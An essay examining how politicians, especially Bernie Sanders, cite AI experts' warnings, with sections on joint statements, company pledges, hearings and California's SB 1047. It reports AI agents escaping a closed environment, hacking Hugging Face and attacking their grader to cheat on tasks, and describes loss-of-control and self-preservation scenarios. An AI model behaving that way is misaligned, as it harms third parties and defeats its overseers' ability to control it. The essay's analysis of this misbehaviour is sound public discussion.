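# How politicians rely on expert warnings about AI risk, and what that reliance risks

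## Who warns about AI, and why legislators depend on their word

Computer scientists have warned since Alan Turing's day that artificial intelligence may cause grave harm. Since 2023 these warnings have often been short joint statements, signed by groups that include Nobel laureates, professors and the heads of the companies that build the most capable systems. Legislators quote the statements in speeches, letters and bills. Few legislators can check whether the warnings are right, so a good part of the legislators' case depends on who gave them.

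Deference is believing or acting on a claim because of who makes it, without judging the reasons oneself, as people do every day with surgeons and electricians. An endorsement, in which a known person puts their name to a claim, a statement or a bill, invites deference. A source cue is information about who is speaking, as distinct from what they say. When Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) wrote to three company heads in August, he introduced the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as "the most cited living scientist in the world". That phrase is a source cue because it indicates how seriously to take Bengio without giving any information about AI.

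### What the warnings are about

Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he names the main dangers as loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. The collective statements are mostly about misuse and loss of control, and about human extinction as the worst outcome either might have.

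Misuse, in which someone who wants to do harm gets help from an AI system, is the easiest risk to picture. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, former US Treasury official Connor Martin cites Anthropic's September 2026 report that users in several unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for research that could aid in building biological weapons.

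Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate describes a passive and an active form. In the passive form, people stop supervising the system because its decisions are too fast or too opaque to follow, because they trust it too much, or because competition pushes firms to automate more than they can oversee. In the active form, the system undermines human control, either because someone designed it to or because of misalignment, which is AI behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. For example, a developer might set a goal carelessly, and the system might reach it in a way the developer never wanted.

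A small version of the active case occurred in the summer of 2026, involving a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own). The swarm broke out of its closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on its assigned tasks. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same defects could have caused a catastrophe.

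Arguments about extinction mostly extend this line of thought to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) summarises four routes that Bengio has described. A malicious person might tell such a system to do something terrible. Its makers might specify its goal badly. It might adopt a subgoal that serves its goal but seriously harms people. Further in the future, something like natural selection might favour systems that act to preserve themselves. Nobody can currently measure how likely any of this is. Some who work closest to the technology put the likelihood very high. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade.

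### Why a legislator cannot settle it alone

The warnings concern systems that do not exist yet. In January 2026 the House of Lords Library told peers that experts agreed AI could not yet undermine human control, that some systems showed rudimentary versions of the abilities needed to do so, and that experts disagreed about when, if ever, the danger would become significant. This was a fair account, but it needed rewriting by the end of July. Even a peer who had studied it carefully would have known only what AI had done up to that winter, when Parliament had to consider what it would do next.

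The evidence is also technical, and the companies hold much of it. To judge the OpenAI incident, a reader has to understand how developers grade a model's work during training and why a model might learn to attack the grader. Two specialist nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, wrote the public account of what went wrong. Amodei proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators employee-level access, and calls this the key step for making safety promises verifiable. If professional evaluators need that access, a committee chair relying on briefing documents can't verify much.

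Legislators also have little time to study AI themselves. Their few aides cover health, taxes, defence and other current issues, and rarely have a background in machine learning. The US Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment to analyse technical subjects for it, but closed it in 1995. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly, which suggests that little in-house advice is available now. AI also changes faster than political institutions, which Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Four years ago, he writes, AI models could barely write a sensible line of code, and now they produce most of the software written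 at the leading AI firms. A legislator who learned the subject well at the start of a term could be badly out of date before the end of it.

### The collective statements, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Bengio and Elon Musk signed it, but no laboratory stopped. Looking back, Amodei thinks the idea made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling strong ones.

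The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May 2023. It declares in a single sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio head the list of signatories, followed by the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some legislators signed too, including the US congressman Ted Lieu and Lord Fairfax, who secured the Lords debate of January 2026. DW pointed out that day that the sentence does not specify what the risks are, how severe they are, what would reduce them or who should act.

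That brevity was deliberate. The Center for AI Safety says it wanted to make common knowledge of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously, so the signatures are most of the content. The Center sorts them into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". It lists Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in the first group, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and the musician Grimes in the second. Politicians who cite "the experts" behind the statement seldom distinguish between the two groups.

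In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a much stronger demand, a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

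Nine months later, after the Hugging Face incident, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026) and later reached 1,386, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. They write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that work deliberately. Anthropic had already suggested in June 2026 that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but warned that rivals would race ahead if one firm stopped alone (The Straits Times, *Anthropic calls for global freeze in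 AI development*, 2026).

Sanders quotes this document in his August letter and describes it as a call for "a pause button". The signatories use the word "pace" instead. They ask for the means to slow down in case the world needs them, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei has since written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

He went further in September and called for companies to slow the improvement of their models now. Musk, Altman and Hassabis each backed him within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). By the end of that month, President Trump and six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

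Within a few years, experts have called for a six-month halt, for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority (without proposing measures), for an open-ended ban, and for research into ways of slowing down. Bengio signed the first three. Amodei signed the extinction statement and the employees' request, but opposes a ban. The claim that "leading scientists want a pause" is therefore true of only some of these people, and only at certain times.

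### Five people whose names recur

Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, studied psychology before earning a doctorate in artificial intelligence. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. He left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he considers it a real possibility that humans will lose control of it.

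Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, holds similar views and has shifted his research to AI safety. His nonprofit, LawZero, relies on donations, several from funders who share his concern.

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and professor at New York University, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He did not sign the extinction statement and thinks fears of human extinction from AI are badly overblown. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, when he left to start a company that builds a different kind of AI from the language models he criticises.

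Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, dropped out of a computer science degree at Stanford. He told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he held no equity in the company. He has asked for regulation many times, though DW noted that he threatened to leave Europe over the EU's first proposals, then partly took it back.

Dario Amodei began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014. Of the five, he has the largest stake on public record. After Anthropic went public in November 2026, he and his six co-founders each held shares worth about $20 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*. All seven have pledged 80% of their holdings to philanthropy, but the pledges are not legally binding. He wants AI development to continue, but more slowly and under new laws.

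People who endorse warnings about AI may have a financial interest in the matter, as may those who issue them. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic was a major customer of Musk's data centres when he wrote "Dario is right". In the same report, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for a concentration of power in Anthropic's hands. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI also had something to lose by calling for a slowdown, because both were preparing to sell stock to the public, and AI shares fell the following week.

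### Four questions inside one warning

A warning about AI usually mixes four kinds of claims: how the systems work, how fast they will improve, what society will do with them, and what law would be best. Amodei's September essay has all four. He describes how the systems work when he reports that agents attacked targets nobody had given them and tried to hack the program that graded them. His fear that a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months is mainly a forecast of speed, though it also assumes something about how well people will defend their computers by then. He also makes predictions about people and states. He expects commercial rivalry to make companies careless and, in a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Chinese projects to pull ahead if American firms slow down by more than their current lead. Finally, he proposes that governments require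 every leading company by law to take in outside evaluators.

Training in machine learning helps a great deal with the claim about the grader, because someone who has spent years building such models knows how training leads them to maximize a score and which kinds of training make this worse. It helps far less with the evaluators. An inspector who works daily among a company's staff may catch problems that outsiders miss, or may come to see things the company's way. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Bank regulators and historians of financial crises have the knowledge to judge whether those supervisors kept their independence and whether they saw trouble coming. An AI researcher who has never studied bank supervision can judge this little better than a legislator can.

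Technical knowledge still matters when the discussion turns to law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors, and drafting such a limit would require an engineer to explain what an inspector can measure. But in the same essay he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. Hinton and Bengio, who know at least as much about neural networks as he does, signed the call for a ban. They and Amodei disagree partly about how rival governments would behave, which a diplomat may be better placed to judge than any of the three.

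## How politicians and commentators cite AI experts

Politicians usually cite AI experts to show that the person giving a warning is eminent, to show that the people who build AI admit the danger, or to hold a company to a promise. Bernie Sanders does all three, often in a single document, so his letters, articles and bills make up much of the record.

### Eminence

The fear that machines will take over the world sounds like science fiction, and a senator who voices it risks ridicule. On CNN, Sanders defended the fear by citing Hinton. He called him "the godfather, Nobel Prize winner of AI", said Hinton expects AI to be smarter than people soon, and concluded that the fear was "not quite so outrageous", according to Fox News' *Sanders rails against AI*. When he announced a bill to pause data centre construction, he deferred to experts more openly than politicians usually do, giving his own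 view and that of "people who know a lot more about this issue than I do" (PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction* has the full remark).

Sen. Bernie Sanders uses the word "expert" loosely. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, an op-ed published by his office, he introduces Hinton and Bengio by their honours and then adds that "more than 1,000 AI experts, including Elon Musk" called for a pause in 2023. Musk has founded and financed AI companies, but he is not an AI researcher, so his signature is weaker evidence than Bengio's about how the systems work.

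The data centre bill itself cites experts. A draft of 24 March 2026 from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the 2023 letter calling for a six-month halt and the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, which it attributes to "artificial intelligence pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and other technology leaders". Neither document proposes a halt to data centre construction. Companies need data centres to train larger models, so there is a case for the connection, but Sanders has to make it himself because the signatories endorsed different proposals.

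In April 2026 Sanders invited American and Chinese scientists to the Capitol and asked whether Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. All four panellists thought not, and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark put the risk higher, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. This was a weak check on Hinton's estimate because Sanders was asking people who had already taken Hinton's side. In the transcript published by Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, the panellist Zeng Yi mentions that he, Tegmark and the policy scholar Xue Lan had all backed the statement on superintelligence. In May, Sanders cited the warnings of the scientists he had convened as grounds for Trump and Xi Jinping to act, in his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*.

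### Admission by the makers

Sanders distrusts most of the people who run AI companies. In a Guardian article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he asks whether Americans are comfortable with Musk, Bill Gates and a few other rich men shaping the future of humanity. A few paragraphs later he quotes Musk, Gates and Amodei on the jobs that AI will destroy. This is consistent if he treats them as hostile witnesses. A lawyer can use a defendant's confession without trusting the defendant, because a confession is a statement against interest, one that can harm the person who makes it.

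It is hard to know whether the claim really goes against the speaker's interests. Musk's prediction that AI and robots will replace all jobs may frighten workers, but it may also please investors in a company that makes robots. Axios noted in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* that some people regard talk of doom as another form of hype for the industry.

Politicians also tend to broaden companies' admissions when they repeat them. On 3 September 2026, Sanders argued for a ban on artificial superintelligence by saying that AI company leaders publicly admit that they don't fully understand the technology and that it is "escaping their control" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). As evidence, the press release says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each acknowledged instances in which their models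 escaped human control and hacked other companies' systems. These admissions are serious, but they concern particular failures. A company can lose control of a model during a test and still believe, rightly or wrongly, that it can control the technology as a whole.

By late November, several Democrats were arguing in the same way. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic had told Axios that recent advances raised doubts about whether the companies could safely release their next models. Senator Mark Kelly responded that "the people inside AI companies are sounding the alarm", and Senator Brian Schatz called the alarm "nearly universal", as Mills (2026) reported in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*. But the insiders did not all agree. Some thought the control problem was technical and fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training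 new models. Because they spoke anonymously, legislators could not ask what each of them worked on or how much they had seen. The senators also drew different conclusions from the report. Kelly wanted safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies, while Sanders wanted an immediate pause.

### A promise held against its author: the letter of 10 August 2026

Sanders wrote to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to demand that they pause AI development. The progressive news site Common Dreams traced the letter's opening claim, about viruses, to a study in the journal *Science*. The table goes through the letter in order.

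| What Sanders writes | What he bases it on | What readers must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AI has created new viruses for the first time | An event: the *Science* study | His inference that this could lead to weapons that kill tens of millions |
| OpenAI lost control of a model, which hacked another company | An event, which OpenAI disclosed | His legal opinion that this was "a clear violation of federal law" |
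| Models at Anthropic and Meta escaped too | Events, known from the companies' own reviews | That the incidents were similar |
| The hack was "an unprecedented event" | The word of a company it targeted | The victim's judgment |
| The incidents "should serve as a wake-up call" | A person: Bengio | Bengio's judgment of what they mean |
| The companies' top scientists want a "pause button" | People: the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* | His paraphrase, which goes further than their text |
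| Nobody can fully understand, predict or control the technology | No source | The whole claim |
| All three companies promised to stop | The companies' own words | That the conditions in the promises now apply |
| AI has reached "a critical threshold" | A person: the head of the CIA | That this official's comparison with nuclear weapons settles the matter |

The letter's strongest claims are about events, because they don't depend on the famous names Sanders cites. Someone who had never heard of Bengio could still check whether an OpenAI model broke into another company's computers. Bengio's remark adds an expert's opinion on how much the event matters. Sanders replies, "I agree", and adds that the companies' own scientists do too.

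His demand, however, depends on the last two rows. The companies' promises were conditional, so Sanders has to show that the conditions have been met. He quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstrips its ability to follow its safety procedures. That policy sorted models into safety levels, each with its own required safeguards. To show a breach, a critic would have to name the level a model had reached and the required safeguard it lacked. Because the commitment says "and/or", Anthropic could also have kept it by delaying a model's release while continuing to train others.

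In 2025 Meta promised to stop development if it assessed a model as having reached the "critical risk threshold" and could not mitigate the risk. OpenAI promised in the same year to "halt further development" at a "critical" level of capability until it had strong safeguards. Each company uses "critical" as a technical term for the top level of a scale that it defines and applies itself. When Sanders writes that AI capabilities "HAVE reached a critical threshold", he uses the word in its everyday sense. He cites the head of the CIA, who called AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons", but no assessment by a company or anyone else that put a model at that top level. An intelligence chief may well know things about AI that the public does not, but this comparison does not show that a model has reached the critical level in OpenAI's policy.

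The September press release repeats the three promises more loosely. It describes the thresholds at Meta and OpenAI as a general inability to operate the technology safely, and Anthropic's condition as technology that "outpaces its own guardrails". Anyone who read only the release would think the promises were broader than they were.

Even so, this is probably the best of Sanders's three ways of citing the industry, because it doesn't require the companies to be wise or honest. They agreed in writing that they ought to stop in some circumstances, but left themselves to decide whether those circumstances had arrived. A legislator can reasonably ask who else should decide. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat and Sanders's partner on the later bill, made a similar point when he objected to voluntary commitments that rest on a company's own tolerance for risk.

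### Coxon's resignation and the replies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he had left Anthropic after four months, giving up his equity in the company. He wrote in a post that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, credits the post with starting a frenzy in Congress.

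Coxon's sentence is mainly about what AI developers believe, and Coxon is well placed to report this after working at two of the leading companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, confirmed that it was true of him. He put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that developers carry on because they have commercial incentives and believe that less responsible developers would otherwise get there first. The exchange, collected by Common Dreams, shows that some people close to the technology sincerely hold this fear, but statements from a few employees of one company cannot show how common it is among developers. The time frames also differed, as Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, about four years away,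 while Hubinger's figure covered ten years.

The post drew more than 110 million views. In *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company still did not know how to make it safe. The comparison explains well why Hubinger's reply alarmed people who had paid little attention to professors. An aircraft maker's head of safety has more reason than anyone else there to reassure passengers, and knows the problems best.

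But an aviation engineer's estimate would draw on decades of flights, crashes and tests of parts, and no such record exists for superintelligence. According to the same article, a 10% figure can be shorthand inside a laboratory for great uncertainty about something without precedent. That makes the number less exact but hardly reassuring, since an aircraft maker with no idea how often its planes would crash would not get permission to fly them.

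The article also lists estimates that measure different things. Hinton gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes that most people survive. Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI alignment chief, expected people to lose control permanently if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment. Politicians who combine such remarks into one warning from "the experts" leave out these differences and conditions.

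Some readers thought Hubinger's post was fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's planned stock market listing. Coxon was harder to accuse of this, since he had just given up his stake. JB Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen asked why Congress was not listening to "the people building the most powerful AI systems in the world". The journalist Jim VandeHei thought Congress should set aside all other business to understand what those people were seeing.

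Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action, but they wanted very different things. Casar wanted hearings and the ban on superintelligence. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Ruben Gallego suggested a select committee. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had introduced the kill switch bill with Lieu, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudence. Coxon's warning could support nearly any of these positions, because he had described a danger without saying which law he favored.

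### The private briefing and the bill

On 16 September, a few days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, Sanders held a private one-hour briefing for senators of both parties. The speakers were Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, in The Next Web, pointed out that no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. This was a change from the Senate's AI Insight Forums of 2023, where technology executives told senators what rules they could accept. The article also said the three speakers had no direct stake in how Congress writes the rules. That is fair as far as money goes, but Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Hinton had signed its call for a ban on superintelligence. Cotra could offer an account of what the agents had done, which senators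 could use whatever they thought of a ban.

Because the meeting was closed, the public knows little about how senators reacted. Hinton warned afterwards that Congress had perhaps a year to set limits, as Fourlis (2026) reported in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, an article for HuffPost Greece. According to the article's automatically generated summary, Hinton proposed a law requiring shut-off mechanisms in advanced models, and Senator Rand Paul objected that it might harm innovation. The summary is weak evidence for Paul's view. Tegmark told Fox that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, 2026), but he is a poor judge of the effect of his own talk.

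Sanders and Casar published their bill a week later. It would ban any AI system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for some violations. Sanders had spent months quoting a Nobel laureate, but he told the Associated Press that "it doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down.'" ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) names two employees of AI companies who endorsed the bill, though they judged the risk differently. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind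 who was not speaking for his employer, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path.

Some people who shared the fear of superintelligence did not endorse the proposed ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that the two lawmakers deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach" (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The bill would also make reliance on experts permanent, since a board of AI specialists would advise the new department. Its sponsors would then have to decide which specialists to choose, as legislators do now.

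The alarm did not quickly produce a law. Company heads agreed that Congress should act, but their agreement did not settle what it should enact. On 10 September, senators from both parties hoped to introduce a more modest safety bill as early as the following week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Four days later, Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were objecting that the Senate talks might let the industry police itself, while OpenAI remained the most supportive (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) thought it unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

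### What legislators ask when experts are in the room

Politicians choose which expert quotations to use in a letter or speech, but at a hearing the expert can reply, add a condition or decline to answer. The hearing record also shows how legislators use the answers.

When Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, senators asked him which regulations he would like. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, also asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules himself. Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to send recommendations for other people. The exchange is in a podcast transcript from Longview Investigations. Kennedy may have been half joking, but he was asking the head of a company to suggest who should supervise it. That can easily lead to regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain.

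On 25 July 2023, the same subcommittee heard Amodei and two university researchers, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. The witnesses were specific about what they did not know. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) expected human-level AI within two decades and possibly within a few years. He acknowledged "a lot of uncertainty about the most extreme risks" and explained that he leaned towards prudence because the possible harm was so great. He also cited other experts, writing that Hinton and LeCun had revised their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. Citing LeCun supports the claim about timing but not Bengio's claim about danger, on which LeCun disagrees with him.

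Some of this care disappeared during the hearing. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, told the witnesses that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away. Bengio answered that it might take a few years or a couple of decades. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, picked up Amodei's recommendation to secure the supply chain for AI chips and asked what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production. The question was reasonable, but it did not address the danger Amodei had come to describe, that AI might within two or three years help many more people carry out biological attacks. Three years later, Blumenthal and Hawley were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

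In April 2026, a House subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives, academics and policy specialists. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed "in any way" that the country might be engineering its own destruction. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He added that the government should seriously fund AI safety research because people needed to know a lot more about how the models work. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, includes no reasons for Atkinson's confidence and no follow-up question asking for them. As reported, his denial is weak evidence of safety, just as a bare number from Hinton is weak evidence of danger.

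British ministers have cited the same warnings but acknowledged more of the disagreement among experts. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, quoted the extinction statement in a speech and credited it to hundreds of leading experts. He then told people that they need not lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen, a disagreement the statement does not mention. He argued for preparing anyway because the consequences would be so serious.

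### Officials who hear the same warnings and disagree

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He seems to agree with Hinton and Bengio that superintelligence would be enormously powerful, and to conclude from this that America must build it before China does. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reasoned similarly when Sanders invited the Chinese scientists, writing that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Adding more eminent signatories to a warning is unlikely to persuade either man, because they disagree with the signatories mostly about China.

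After tech CEOs asked for regulation, House Speaker Mike Johnson played down his own role and spoke instead of a "partnership" with them. In mid-September, an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), described the industry's warnings as "slamming into political intransigence". Johnson's position also relies on experts, since the companies' specialists would presumably do much of the judging in a partnership.

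One senior Democrat did not believe Coxon. "I think he's wrong," this committee leader told Solender anonymously, adding that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker gave no reason to think Coxon was mistaken about AI, so this was still a judgment mostly about the source. The same lawmaker supported a select committee on AI, saying that learning the subject in depth would waste staff time when such a panel could "do that work for me".

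### Whether the citation came before the view

A quotation in a speech does not show that the expert changed the politician's mind, and in several of these cases the dates suggest otherwise. Sanders quoted Coxon's warning and wrote, "That is why I will soon be introducing legislation to ban superintelligence." But he had announced that legislation on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned.

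The kill switch bill has a similar history. A news report posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), presents the bill as a response to OpenAI's admission that its models had hacked another company. But the posted draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, as Virtualization Review noted in *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). Lieu had signed the extinction statement three years earlier. The breach strengthened his case for a bill he already wanted, and Coxon gave him another argument in September.

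Experts may still have influenced either man. Sanders held a public discussion with Hinton months before proposing any ban, and Hinton may have convinced him then. A politician can add a citation to a view that came from an earlier conversation, and the public record seldom includes that conversation. Luna's call for a special session looks more like a direct reaction, since she made it the day after Coxon's post. But the post had spread widely online by then, and as a member of Congress she had good reason to respond whether or not it had persuaded her.

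## Two disputes over which experts to believe

An eminent supporter helps a politician less when the other side has one too. In California in 2024, scientists of similar standing campaigned for and against an AI safety bill. In Brussels a year later, a group of academics accused the president of the European Commission of listening to the wrong people.

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses of the legislature passed it that August. The final text applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which no company had yet reported reaching. The developer of such a model would have had to publish a safety plan, keep the ability to shut down every copy under its control, and hire an outside auditor each year. It would also have had to take reasonable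 care to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The attorney general could have sued a developer that failed to do so or breached its other duties, but nobody would have needed a licence to train or release a model.

Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell wrote to the state's leaders in support of the bill on 7 August, together with Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard. They called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that companies would still assess their own risks. They argued that the next generation of models might make catastrophes possible, and that the state should therefore make careful development a legal duty. Of the four, only Lessig could speak with authority about the legal duty, since the others' expertise was in the models.

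The best-known opponent was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who built ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that helped start the boom in neural networks. In a Fortune article on 6 August, under a headline that called her the "Godmother of AI", she argued that the bill would punish developers for what other people did with their models. She also expected it to damage open models, which anyone can download and modify, because programmers would not build on something its maker might have to switch off. She said this would hurt universities too, because they depend on open models. She wrote that she was "not anti-AI governance", and her article did not argue that advanced AI was safe.

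Yann LeCun did argue something close to that. On social media he called the fear of extinction behind the bill an illusion and predicted that regulating research would be ruinous. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep learning team, thought the state should regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. He wrote in his newsletter that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and that it makes little sense to hold the motor's maker responsible for both.

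Bengio answered Li in Fortune a week later. He stressed that the bill would not affect small developers and would require the largest ones to do roughly what they had already promised to do voluntarily.

Several of these people had money or a job at stake. Li had founded a start-up, World Labs, with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm campaigning against the bill. LeCun worked for Meta, which releases open models and opposed the bill. Ng ran a fund that invests in AI start-ups and sat on Amazon's board. On the other side, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored the bill, and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems for safety. He gave up his stake in July after critics said the law would bring the company business. Hinton and Li had both been early investors in Cohere, a Canadian AI company, but they took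 opposite sides. A financial interest is a good reason to check someone's argument, but here it would have been a poor way to predict each person's view.

### How politicians used the two camps

Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" on 16 August. She cited Li in support, describing her as one of the world's leading thinkers on AI. Wiener's press releases presented Hinton and Bengio as the godfathers of AI and the most cited researchers in the field. Li has been called the godmother of AI, so a state legislator could not have decided which side to believe by titles alone.

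Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he did not reject Hinton's warning. He objected to the way the bill sorted models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

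Newsom's claim about small models is technical, and later events support both sides. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones on many tests. By the company's account, the final training run for its base model cost less than $6 million, so the model could have fallen below a $100 million threshold. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 came from OpenAI, one of the handful of companies Wiener had in mind.

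On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three advisers would help him design better safeguards: Li; Jennifer Chayes, the Berkeley computing dean; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar and former justice of the state's supreme court. Cuéllar brought legal knowledge that most of the famous experts lacked. But Newsom had picked the bill's most prominent scientific critic and none of its scientific supporters, which made it look as though he had chosen advisers for the advice they would give. Their report still prepared the way for SB 53, a narrower law that he signed a year later.

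### Technology or law?

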